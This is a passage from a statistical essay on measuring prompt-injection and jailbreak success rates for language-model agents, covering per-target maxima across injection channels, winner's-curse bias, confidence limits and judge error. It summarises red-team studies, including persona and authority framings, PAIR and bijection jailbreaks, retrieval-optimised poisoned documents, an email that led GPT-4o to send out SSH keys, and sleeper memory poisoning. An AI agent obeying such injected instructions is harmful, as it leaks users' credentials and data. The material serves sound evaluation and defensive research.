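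The gap between F and M measures only one kind of interaction between target and channel, which statisticians call a crossover interaction: the better channel changes from one target to another. Suppose outputs lead descriptions by 60 points on one model and by 5 points on another. The choice of channel matters far more for the first model, but the gap is zero because outputs are the better channel for both.

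For two channels, the gap has a simple formula. Let d(i) be the description rate minus the output rate on target i. The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them. Applying this to each target gives M, and applying it to the two averages gives F, so

M − F = (average of |d(i)| − |average of d(i)|) / 2

If every d(i) has the same sign, the two averages are equal and the gap is zero.

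### Two models from one suite

The Slack results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash give the clearest example.

| Model | Output | Description | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Average | 58% | 51% | 97% |

The best fixed channel is outputs, with a 58% success rate. An attacker who knows which model is running and which channel that model is weak to succeeds 97% of the time, which is 39 points higher. The formula gives the same gap. The two differences are −92 and +78, so the average absolute difference is 85, the average difference is −7, and (85 − 7) / 2 = 39.

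This pair exaggerates what an attacker would usually gain. Of the 52 combinations of model and suite in the study, these two have the widest lead in each direction. Each channel is also better for one of the two targets, so any fixed choice is wrong half the time. If outputs had been the better channel for both, the gap would have been zero.

### The Adaptive Attack Rate on thirteen models

Sakib and colleagues did the calculation for their whole panel, with one model on one suite as the target. In the first version of the paper they call the higher of a target's two rates its Adaptive Attack Rate (AAR), and in a later one its worst-surface ASR:

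AAR(i) = max(ASR(i, output), ASR(i, description))

The "adaptive" attacker here knows the better channel for each target from the start. They don't learn anything during the attack, and they never change the payload.

AAR averages 46.5%, compared with 37.5% for outputs, the best fixed channel. This gain of 9.1 points (calculated before rounding) is less than a quarter of the corresponding gap for the chosen pair. The two channels' rates differ by an average of about 24 points per target, compared with 85 for the chosen pair.

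Attacks through outputs succeeded more often on 31 of the 52 targets, attacks through descriptions succeeded more often on 18, and three targets were tied. Only the 18 contribute to the gap, because outputs did at least as well on the others. Eight of the 18 are Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4 targets, and these eight account for about four-fifths of the gap. The gap is 4.4 points without Gemini 3 Flash, 7.4 without GPT-5.4, and 2.1 without either.

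The 95% interval for the 9.1 points runs from 4.4 to 14.3 when Sakib and colleagues resample the 52 combinations. When they resample whole models, the interval for the average underestimate from testing outputs alone runs from 1.6 to 21.1. The wider interval better indicates what another panel might show, because the result depends heavily on whether the panel includes a model like Gemini 3 Flash. The gain is probably also slightly overestimated, since the higher of two measured rates is sometimes higher only by chance.

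For most of these models, then, the attacker gains little from being able to choose the channel. But for Gemini 3 Flash, a test through outputs would have reported 8.8% instead of 74.6%, even though the model's own gap between F and M is zero because descriptions are always the attacker's better channel. The gap between F and M describes a set of targets, so a buyer of one model should instead compare the channel in the published test with the worst channel their deployment leaves open.

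### What counts as a target

The per-target maximum can change a great deal with the definition of a target, even when the data stay the same. Suppose one model is tested on ten tasks, and repeating an attack always gives the same result. A payload succeeds on tasks 1 to 5 when it is placed in a tool's output, and on tasks 4 to 8 when it is placed in a description.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Rate |
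|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| At least one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

If the target is the model, both channels have a rate of 50%, so the maximum is 50%. If each task is a separate target, the maximum is 1 on the first eight tasks and 0 on the last two, so the average is 80%. This average always equals the union rate over tasks, because the largest of several zeros and ones is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1.

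The three figures assume different things about the attacker. To reach 50%, an attacker would normally need to know which channel works better on this model, but here the channels tie. To reach 80% with one payload per task, the attacker must know which task the user will set and which channel works for it. An attacker who knows neither can reach the same 80%, the union figure, if they can write to both channels and try each, and if the first attempt doesn't alert anyone.

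The per-task maximum and the union can differ when outcomes vary between runs. If attacks through each of two channels succeed on a task half the time, the maximum for that task is 50%, but an attacker who tries both channels succeeds 75% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. A tester who runs each task once per channel gets the same value for both measures, because each result is either 0 or 1.

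Dividing the targets more finely never lowers the maximum. The proof is the same as for F ≤ M, because F is the maximum for an attacker who treats the whole test as one target. Sakib and colleagues publish suite-level rates, which are enough to calculate four versions of the maximum for their panel.

| What the attacker knows | Target | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only which channel is better overall | The whole panel | 37.5% |
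| The kind of task | One suite | 38.5% |
| The model | One model | 45.2% |
| The model and the kind of task | One model on one suite | 46.5% |

Nearly all the gain comes from knowing the model. Knowing only that the agent does office work rather than banking adds about one point.

The next step would be to treat each pair of user task and attacker's goal as a target. The published averages don't give the share of pairs that fell to at least one channel, because they don't show whether the two channels succeeded on the same pairs. Within each combination of model and suite, though, that share must be at least the higher of the two channels' success rates, and at most their sum or 100%, whichever is lower. Averaged over the 52 combinations, it lies between 46.5% and about 63%. So the freedom to choose between two channels could raise the success rate by 9 points or by as much as 25 on the same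 runs, depending on what counts as a target.

### Unions over variants of an attack

The proof of the inequalities also works when c is anything else the attacker chooses, such as the wording of the payload or the settings of an attack program. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) apply the idea to variants of jailbreak attacks in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. Their paper is separate from the MLCommons benchmark and involves no agents or tools. The target is a single harmful prompt put to a model.

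They propose two measures. If W(v) is the set of prompts on which variant v succeeds and P is the set of all prompts in the test, Union Coverage is

UC = |W(v₁) ∪ W(v₂) ∪ …| / |P|

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

where the best and the mean run over all the variants. A VSM of zero means every variant does equally well, while a value near 1 means that the best variant is far above the rest.

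Two attacks were tested on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In the first, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. Combining three templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting gives nine variants. The second, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target a letter-substitution code, then sends the request in that code. Combining six settings for the number of unchanged letters with six for the number of examples gives 36 variants.

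| Attack and model | Best variant | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The difference is most striking for Llama-3.1-8B, where the best single variant worked on about one prompt in six, but at least one variant worked on 43 of the 100 prompts.

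Maple and colleagues point out that the best variant's success rate leaves out prompts on which only other variants succeed. A reader can't recover these from a table of success rates by variant, because the table doesn't show how far the successes overlap. Maple and colleagues expect the objection that the best variant's rate is the right one to report because it represents what an attacker can actually do, and they accept that it correctly describes the strongest single variant.

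Their explanation is that the variants are complementary, meaning they break different prompts. The PAIR results give this only weak support. With one round of rewriting, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of prompts on Mistral-7B, and at least one template succeeded on 48%. If the templates' successes were independent, the expected union would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%. With three rounds, the expected figure is 93% and the observed one is 88%. The observed unions on Qwen3-0.6B are also slightly below those expected under independence. So the templates don't seem to specialise in different prompts, and running a single template three times might have raised coverage by a similar amount if its results vary from run to run. The extra successes are real in either case, but a defender would want to know whether they came from a new kind of attack or from repeated attempts.

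The VSM is harder to interpret, because the mean depends on which variants the tester listed. On Mistral-7B, bijection learning's best rates all come from the six variants that leave all 26 letters unchanged, which by the paper's definition don't disguise the request. If the tester had listed only those six, the VSM would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, and the best rate would still have been 81%. Adding useless variants raises the VSM without helping the attacker. Union Coverage also depends on the list, but adding useless variants doesn't change it.

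The VSM also doesn't capture interactions between channel and target, which are the reason to compute a per-target maximum. With outputs and descriptions as the two variants, the best average across the panel of thirteen models is 37.5% and the mean of the two averages is 34.5%. The VSM is therefore only 0.08, which indicates that the choice of channel hardly matters, even though it changes the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash by 66 percentage points.

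### A maximum with no gap

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives an example in which F equals M. The study tests attacks on GPT-4o mini in 20 scenarios, four in each of five categories, with the payload in the output of the first tool. The attacker chooses how to frame the payload, which can claim authority, make a plain request ("neutral"), present the action as helpful to the user, or tell the agent that it has entered a new role ("persona"). The table shows successes out of four.

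| Framing | Calendar theft | Email redirection | File theft | Privilege escalation | Data deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 (60%) |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 (25%) |
| Helpful | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 (55%) |
| Persona | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 (75%) |
| Highest in each category | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 (75%) |

An attacker who knew the best framing for each category would succeed in 15 scenarios, or 75%. An attacker who always used the persona framing would do as well, because it is best or tied for best in all five categories. The equality condition explains this match, which Rashidi calls a coincidence. But each category has only four scenarios, so one different outcome moves its rate by 25 percentage points. A larger test might well find a category in which another framing is better.

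The zero gap also applies only when the target is a category. The per-category counts don't show whether two framings succeeded in the same scenarios, so the union over framings could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. The table contradicts Rashidi's claim that 75% is the ceiling because no framing succeeded in five of the scenarios. Two of those five are data-deletion scenarios, but the helpful and persona framings each succeeded in three of the four scenarios in that category, so there can be at most one in which every framing failed.

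Another part of the study does give results for each scenario. Rashidi kept the authority framing and moved the payload between the outputs of the first, second and later tools the agent calls. The first tool was the best fixed position, with a success rate of 60%. Choosing the best position for each category raises this to 65%, because file theft worked better from the second tool. Choosing it for each scenario gives 75%, since the payload worked in at least one position in 15 of the 20 scenarios. Rashidi presents this 75% as the result of planting the payload in every tool's output at once, but nobody ran that attack. The figure combines results from separate runs, and repeating the payload within one run might make an agent more suspicious or more compliant.

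### Origins in research on image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers developed this way of counting before language-model agents existed. They have many procedures that find small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures correctly, one procedure fools it on 40 of them, and another fools it on a different 40. If only one procedure is tested, 60% of the pictures appear safe, but only 20% withstand both.

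Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), therefore advised testers to take the worst result over all attacks for each picture, rather than the average result of the best attack. In 2020, Croce and Hein turned this advice into a standard test that combined four attacks needing no tuning and counted a picture as safe only if the classifier withstood all four. The share of safe pictures is 1 − U in the notation above, with pictures as targets and attacks as channels. Sakib and colleagues cite both papers as forerunners of their own comparison, which applies the same reasoning to the place where the payload enters.

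An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can try all four attacks in private and use only the altered picture that works, so the union fairly describes what they can do. An attacker targeting an agent often has to plant the payload before the user has set a task, and a failed attempt may stay in a mailbox where someone can find it.

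## Sampling error in an estimated maximum

The per-target maximum is defined by the true chance of success through each channel, but a tester has only rates measured over a limited number of attempts. The obvious estimate is the higher of each target's measured rates. On average this estimate is too high, because luck as well as true effectiveness can give a channel the higher measured rate. Van Hasselt recounts in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) that researchers in several fields have rediscovered this bias, which is called the "winner's curse" in the study of auctions and the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis.

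### Why the higher of two estimates is too high

Take one target, and let p̂(c) be its measured success rate through channel c. Suppose each measured rate is right on average, so that E[p̂(c)] = p(c), where E is the average over many repetitions of the whole test. The highest measured rate is at least as large as the measured rate for any particular channel:

max_c p̂(c) ≥ p̂(c)

Taking averages of both sides gives E[max p̂] ≥ p(c). Since this holds for every channel, it holds for the best one:

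E[max_c p̂(c)] ≥ max_c p(c)

The proof doesn't require the channels' results to be independent. Van Hasselt shows that the two sides are equal only if the channel with the highest true success rate always has the highest estimated rate. If several channels tie for the highest true rate, all of them must always have the highest estimated rate.

For example, if an attack succeeds half the time through either of two channels and a tester makes ten independent attempts through each, the two counts of successes differ by 1.76 on average. The higher count lies half that distance above their midpoint, which averages 5, so the expected maximum is 5.88 out of ten, or 58.8%. Over many such targets, each channel's own average would settle near 50%, and the tester would report that choosing the channel gains an attacker 8.8 percentage points when it gains nothing. Averaging over more targets doesn't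 remove this excess, because the higher count is never below the midpoint on any target.

The expected excess of the estimated maximum over the true maximum grows with the number of channels. With five channels, all truly at 50%, the expected maximum after ten attempts each is 68.1%. More attempts reduce the excess slowly. For two channels tied at 50%, it is about 0.28/√n, where n is the number of attempts per channel, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. With one attempt on each of these two channels, the expected maximum is 75%. Dividing targets finely increases the excess because a tester with a fixed budget then has fewer attempts for each target.

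### The excess in the thirteen-model study

Sakib and colleagues made between 25 and 144 attempts per channel for each combination of model and suite. If two channels both had a true success rate of 50%, the higher measured rate would exceed it by an average of 5.6 points with 25 attempts per channel and 2.3 points with 144. Most combinations weren't tied, though, and the excess is small when one channel leads by a wide margin. For GPT-4.1 on Slack, outputs led by 92 points, and sampling error with 25 attempts would be very unlikely to reverse that lead.

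If the published rates are the true ones and the attempts are independent, the estimated maximum should exceed the true maximum by roughly two-thirds of a point, averaged over the 52 combinations. Correcting for this would reduce the 9.1-point gain from choosing the channel to about 8.4. DeepSeek V3 and the three Mistral models, whose success rates are often similar across channels, account for nearly four-fifths of the excess. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 contribute almost none. Without those two models, the measured gain was only 2.1 points, of which about 0.8 could be sampling error.

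This calculation may err in either direction. Noise widens the published gaps between channels, so their order looks less likely to reverse than it is. However, both channels were tested on the same pairs of user task and attacker's goal. Including a pair that is easy to attack through both channels raises both rates and has less effect on which is higher.

### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

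The simplest remedy is to keep the data that choose the channel apart from the data that measure it. The tester divides a target's tasks at random into two halves, finds the channel with the higher rate in one half, and reports that channel's rate in the other. Suppose the 40 attempts through each channel came out like this:

| | Output | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Half A (20 attempts) | 12 | 9 |
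| Half B (20 attempts) | 10 | 11 |
| All 40 | 22 (55%) | 20 (50%) |

The plain maximum is 55%. Outputs had the highest success rate in half A and succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts in half B, so the split-sample estimate is 50%. The tester can then swap the halves. Descriptions had the highest success rate in half B and succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts in half A, or 45%. The average of the two estimates is 47.5%. Statisticians call the version with the swap cross-fitting. It uses all the data both to choose channels and to measure them, but never uses the same attempt to choose a channel and then measure it.

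This estimate is never too high on average, because chance successes in the half of the attempts used to pick a channel don't affect its results in the other half. It can be too low, because the tester sometimes picks the worse channel. The table below gives the expected result of both methods with ten attempts per channel, split five and five, and ties settled by a coin toss.

| True rates | True maximum | Plain maximum | Split-sample estimate |
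|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 62.1% | 54.7% |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

In the middle row, sample splitting produces a larger error than the one it is meant to correct. Van Hasselt proves that this can happen with any version of cross-validation, which includes sample splitting. He also cites earlier proofs that no estimator of the maximum is unbiased in general, even for two normally distributed quantities. The direction of the error may matter more than its size, because a tester who wants to claim that an attacker can do at least this well should prefer an estimate that errs low.

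*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared such corrections in simulations of marketing experiments. Cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, and the plain maximum did best when they were far apart. The paper also distinguishes how far an estimate is from the best option's true rate from how far it is from the chosen option's true rate. In the 60% and 40% example, a tester who uses all ten attempts picks the weaker channel about 19% of the time, so the chosen channel's true rate averages 56.3%. The plain maximum of 62.1% overstates the best channel's true rate by about two points and the chosen channel's by almost six. Someone estimating the per-target maximum needs the first comparison, while someone who picks descriptions for their high score and then reports that "descriptions succeed 62% of the time" needs the second.

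Sakib and colleagues ran something close to a split-sample test on their panel. For each combination of model and suite, they picked the channel using a few pairs and measured it on the rest. The average success rate was 41.3% when they picked using one pair, 44.1% with five and 44.7% with ten. The plain maximum was 46.5%, and outputs alone gave 37.5%. Since the split-sample figure tends to be too low and the plain maximum too high, the true value for these two channels and this payload probably lies near or between 44.7% and 46.5%, so most of the gain over outputs alone is real.

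They also chose each model's channel from its results on three suites and measured it on the fourth, which gave an attack success rate of 44.0%. This picked the more vulnerable channel in 76.9% of cases. The rate was 6.6 points higher than with outputs alone, but the 95% interval from resampling whole models runs from −1.5 to 18.2, so another set of models might show no gain. Choosing the channel from the results of other developers' models gave 30.5%, which is lower than always using outputs. An attacker apparently needs some experience with the model itself, though not much.

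### A lower limit that allows for the choice

A tester may want a figure that the true maximum very probably exceeds. An ordinary 95% lower confidence limit for the winning channel doesn't provide one, because the tester picked that channel for its high result. The standard correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error among the channels. With k channels and a 5% overall error rate, the tester calculates a one-sided lower limit for each channel at an error rate of 5%/k, then takes the highest of these limits.

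The chance that any limit lies above its channel's true rate is at most k × 5%/k = 5%. If none does, the highest limit is no higher than the highest true rate. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that this argument holds however the channels' errors depend on each other, provided each limit is valid on its own.

For Gemini 3 Flash on the banking suite, the payload succeeded in 112 of 144 attempts through descriptions and 8 of 144 through outputs. With two channels, each lower limit has an error rate of 2.5%, and the limits are about 70% and 2%. If the attempts were independent, a tester could say with 95% confidence that the higher true rate is at least 70%. The correction lowers the higher limit by only about one percentage point, from 71%. Small samples lower it far more. With seven successes in ten attempts through one channel and five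 in ten through the other, the higher corrected limit is 35%.

Bonferroni's method widens the interval to account for every channel, including those with no realistic chance of being the best. Zrnic and Fithian propose a "zoom correction" that concentrates the permitted error on the close competitors, so the interval approaches the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, instead add controlled randomness to the choice of winner and then correct for that choice. They report shorter intervals than existing methods, with selection almost as good.

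Combining separate limits is a weak way to bound an average over many targets. With thirteen models, four suites and two channels, this method requires 104 limits, each with an error rate of about 0.05%. A lower limit for the split-sample average is likely to be more useful there.

### Attempts that share a task

All these calculations are too confident if they treat related attempts as independent. One user task paired with nine attacker's goals gives nine attempts, but if the task never leads the agent to open the poisoned tool, all nine fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. They add to the usual variance a term for every pair of results from the same cluster:

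SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_i and s_j are two different scores from one cluster, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. When results in a cluster tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the clustered standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

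Suppose 45 attempts consist of five user tasks with nine goals each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimated success rate is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 times what it would be if the attempts were independent, so the 45 attempts give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Resampling can account for this as long as the tester draws whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test.
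2. For each task drawn, include all its attempts through every channel, so that the comparison between channels stays matched.
3. Choose the channel again from the new data and recalculate the estimate.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and use the spread of the results.

AgentDojo's pairs share attacker's goals as well as user tasks. In the thirteen-model study, the combination of model and goal accounted for more of the variation than that of model and channel, so resampling user tasks alone would probably make the interval too narrow. Sakib and colleagues keep each pair's two channel results together when they resample and also resample whole models, but they don't describe grouping pairs by task or goal.

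Resampling has its own weakness when two channels have the same true success rate. One of them will nearly always score higher in the data by chance, and resampling treats that difference as real. Berman and colleagues discuss this problem and propose a method that checks whether the options are close and, if so, uses different critical values.

Running the same tasks again reduces only part of the error. In an example by Miller, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking it any number of times cuts it by at most two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions are on the list. Lowering the temperature to zero, as in the thirteen-model study, doesn't avoid the problem, because the model may always comply with a task it would otherwise have complied with 60% of the time.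 *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements clustered errors and matched comparisons for tables of evaluation results.

### Pulling small samples towards the average

A hierarchical model attacks the excess directly, by treating extreme results from small samples with suspicion. It assumes that the true rates of different targets vary around a common average, estimates how much they vary, and moves each measured rate towards that average:

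adjusted rate = average + w × (measured rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + v)

τ² is the variance of the true rates between targets, and v is the sampling variance of the measured rate. Suppose the average is 50% and true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Eight successes in ten attempts give w = 0.47 and an adjusted rate of 64%. Eighty in a hundred give w = 0.90 and 77%. The tester then takes the maximum of the adjusted rates, which contains less luck than the maximum of the raw ones.

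The accuracy of the result depends on the assumption about how rates vary. The statistical model should let a channel's effect differ between language models, and perhaps between suites. A single channel effect for all targets would pull the estimates for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 towards each other and erase the differences that make the per-target maximum worth estimating. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a stylised example in which the predicted benefit of the chosen option is entirely illusory, even though the model is accurate overall and the analyst splits the sample. This happens because the choice falls where data are sparse and the model is wrong. A channel with only a few attempts carries the same risk.

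### Errors that more attempts do not remove

Sampling error shrinks as a tester adds tasks and attempts. The shortfall from attacks that nobody ran does not, and the clearest case is a test with no successes at all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred failed attacks with no successes therefore give an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 payloads in tool outputs, which gives an upper limit of 0.74%. Overlap between the attempts would raise that limit, but even if they were worth only 40 independent attempts, it would be 7.2%. When Sakib and colleagues put the same payloads in tool descriptions, GPT-5.4 followed 18% to 41% of them, depending on the suite.

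The limit of 0.74% is statistically correct, but it applies only to one payload template, placed in tool outputs, on tasks like those in the test. Ten times as many failures would have lowered it to 0.07% without changing the success rate through descriptions. The limit also doesn't cover better payloads in the same channel, such as those from the attacker that Guo and colleagues trained.

More attempts don't reduce errors in judging success either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If the judge's FPR is 5%, the measured rate will be about 5% even if no attack succeeds, whether the test has a hundred attempts or a million.

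For an accurate judge, the total error of an estimated maximum has two parts. Let M̂ be the estimate, M_tested the true maximum over the attacks in the test, and M_all the true maximum over every attack open to the attacker:

M̂ − M_all = (M̂ − M_tested) − (M_all − M_tested)

The first bracket is sampling error, which is positive on average for the plain maximum. The second is the shortfall from untested attacks, which is never negative and doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Because these have opposite effects on the estimate, a plain maximum from small samples can be above or below what the attacker could achieve. A confidence interval calculated from the tested attacks can't measure the shortfall.

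## When a measured rate is a lower bound, and when it is not

Suppose a tester plants one fixed payload in a tool's output and measures an ASR of 30%. A real attacker could run the same attack, or a better one if they know one, so they should succeed at least 30% of the time, which makes the measured rate a lower bound. Rashidi, for example, describes the rates for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku as lower bounds for an informed attacker. This reasoning holds only under conditions that tests of agents often don't meet.

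### The argument and its conditions

Let a₀ be the tested attack (a particular payload in a particular channel), and let p(i, a) be the true probability that attack a succeeds on target i. The test estimates the average of p(i, a₀) over the targets. A real attacker uses some attack a(i) against target i. The tested attack's rate is a lower bound on this attacker's success rate if

average of p(i, a(i)) ≥ average of p(i, a₀)

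An attacker who copies a₀ meets this condition with equality. An attacker who always picks the best available attack also meets it, as long as a₀ is available, because the highest p(i, a) for a target is at least p(i, a₀).

To apply this to a real attacker, a tester has to assume five things:

- Access: the attacker can write to the tested channel.
- Goals and deployment: the attacker wants the same things as the attacker in the test, and the deployed agent has the same model, tools and instructions as the tested one.
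- Judging: the test doesn't count more successes than there were.
- Delivery: the payload reaches the agent at least as often as it did in the test.
- Knowledge: the attacker knows enough to avoid choosing something worse than a₀.

The argument is about the tested attack's true rate, which can differ from the measured rate because of sampling error. A tester with a small sample should therefore start from a lower confidence limit instead of the measured rate.

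Uesato and colleagues set out this idea for image classifiers in 2018, before language-model agents, in a paper on the dangers of evaluating against weak attacks. A classifier's security depends on how it performs under the worst change an attacker is allowed to make to a picture, but a tester can only measure how it performs under the changes that a particular procedure finds. They showed that some published defences had only made damaging changes harder to find, and that a different procedure could break these defences.

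Any of the five conditions can fail in tests of agents. Studies of image classifiers meet most of them almost automatically, because the attacker gives the altered image directly to the classifier and a wrong label counts as a success.

### Easier goals and different deployments

A test's goals may be easier than the attacker's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from the 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues. With no jailbreak, the reported ASR on these prompts ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in a few categories. One of those categories was adult content, which includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. An attacker who wants help that a provider actually forbids can't expect to succeed that often.

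The same problem affects agent tests in which a few easy goals dominate the average, as two of the seven goals did in the coding tasks of Guo and colleagues. For payloads in documentation, the average over all seven was about 22%, which is a poor estimate of the success rate for an attacker who wants one of the other five. Reporting a rate for each goal avoids this problem.

A different deployment can raise or lower the rate. In Rashidi's tests, Claude Haiku followed none of the 20 payloads planted in the output of the first tool, but in nine of those runs it answered without calling any tool. Those nine included all four data-deletion scenarios, where it often declined the task or suggested doing it by hand. In the other 11 runs Haiku called a tool and the attack failed every time, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 24% if the runs were independent. These results don't support Rashidi's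 conclusion that Haiku's rate would rise towards GPT-4o mini's 60% in a deployment that forced it to use tools. The nine scenarios might have been easier to attack, but nothing in the data shows that they were.

A lower bound can also go out of date. Once a tester publishes a payload, a developer can filter it out or train the model to ignore it, and the attack that produced the bound stops working. Other attacks may still succeed, but someone would have to measure them.

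### Judges that count failures as successes

Chouldechova and colleagues show that one judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Their formula is expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true attack success rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of about 76% and an FPR of about 16% on the first system, compared with about 90% and 30% on the second.

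| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Real successes it counts (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures it counts as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The 46% is a valid lower bound for system A, because the judge misses more successes than it invents. The 60% isn't one for system B. In general, the expected ASR is higher than the true rate when

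FPR × (1 − α) > (1 − TPR) × α

When few attacks succeed, nearly all runs are failures, so even a small FPR produces many false successes. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% overstates every true rate below one-third. If the true rate is 2%, the expected measured ASR is 6.7%, more than three times as high. Low rates measured by a language-model judge therefore need the most checking before anyone calls them lower bounds.

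If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

α = (expected ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both columns of the table then give 50%. The tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each system by checking a sample of runs by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues cite several reasons why the errors differ. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare on other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may also confuse the model and make it ramble, which some judges count as a success.

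A judge that wrongly counts failures as successes inflates the measured rate more when a test counts a goal as achieved if any of several attempts works. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of miscounting each failed attempt, a tester who makes 50 attempts that all fail will still record a success about 39% of the time.

Checks written in code make fewer errors of this kind, but still some. Rashidi's first scoring program counted a success if the attacker's address or other target appeared anywhere in the run's record and the agent had called any tool that could take an action, even for an unrelated reason. This produced five false successes in 460 runs, which Rashidi corrected. A second bug kept the payload from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position, so those attacks could not succeed. The scoring bug could have made the reported rates too high to serve as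 lower bounds, while the delivery bug could only make them lower, which leaves a lower bound valid but less informative.

### Tests that guarantee delivery

An agent has to read a payload before it can follow it, so a test that ensures the agent reads the payload measures only how often it then complies. That rate can be much higher than the attacker's success rate, as Rashidi's results for GPT-4o mini show. When the payload was in the first tool's output, the agent reached it in 18 of 20 runs and followed it in 12. When it was in the second tool's output, the agent reached it in only seven of 20 runs and followed it in four, a success rate of 20%. A test that made the agent read the second tool's output might have measured a rate of about 57%.

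Chang, Bao and colleagues argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most tests of indirect prompt injection skip the delivery step. Some tests put the payload in the latest email and have the user ask about that email. Others search a collection containing only the malicious text, or require the user's question to include special words. The researchers instead used 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, with 100 ordinary queries for each. For every query, they added one malicious text and checked whether it was among the five documents the system retrieved. The system never retrieved an ordinary payload from any collection, so the attack success rate for such payloads was zero, however readily a model would have obeyed them.

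An attacker can also improve delivery, so that result doesn't make the attack harmless. Chang and colleagues put a short string, usually about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), in front of the payload. They chose it by repeatedly calling the embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so the system can find the documents closest to a query. With this string, the system retrieved the malicious text nearly every time in most of the collections. In the two hardest collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per query.

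Chang and colleagues then measured the attack from end to end, with a payload meant to make the system answer "Yes" to every question. They describe the success rate as often close to 1. It averages about 65% across all the combinations of language model and collection they report, and ranges from 10% to 100%. In a test with several cooperating agents, one poisoned email led GPT-4o to send out SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in about 80% of trials.

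These end-to-end rates are lower bounds only for an attacker who can build such a string. The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask and have access to the system's embedding model or a similar one. A string built using a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family got the text retrieved only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embedding model.

Attacks on an agent's memory add a further stage. In the attack that Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call sleeper memory poisoning, a document gets an assistant to store a false memory about its user, such as a preference for uploading files to a particular site. The assistant must later retrieve that memory in another conversation and act on it:

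P(success) = P(stores) × P(retrieves, given that it stores) × P(uses, given that it retrieves)

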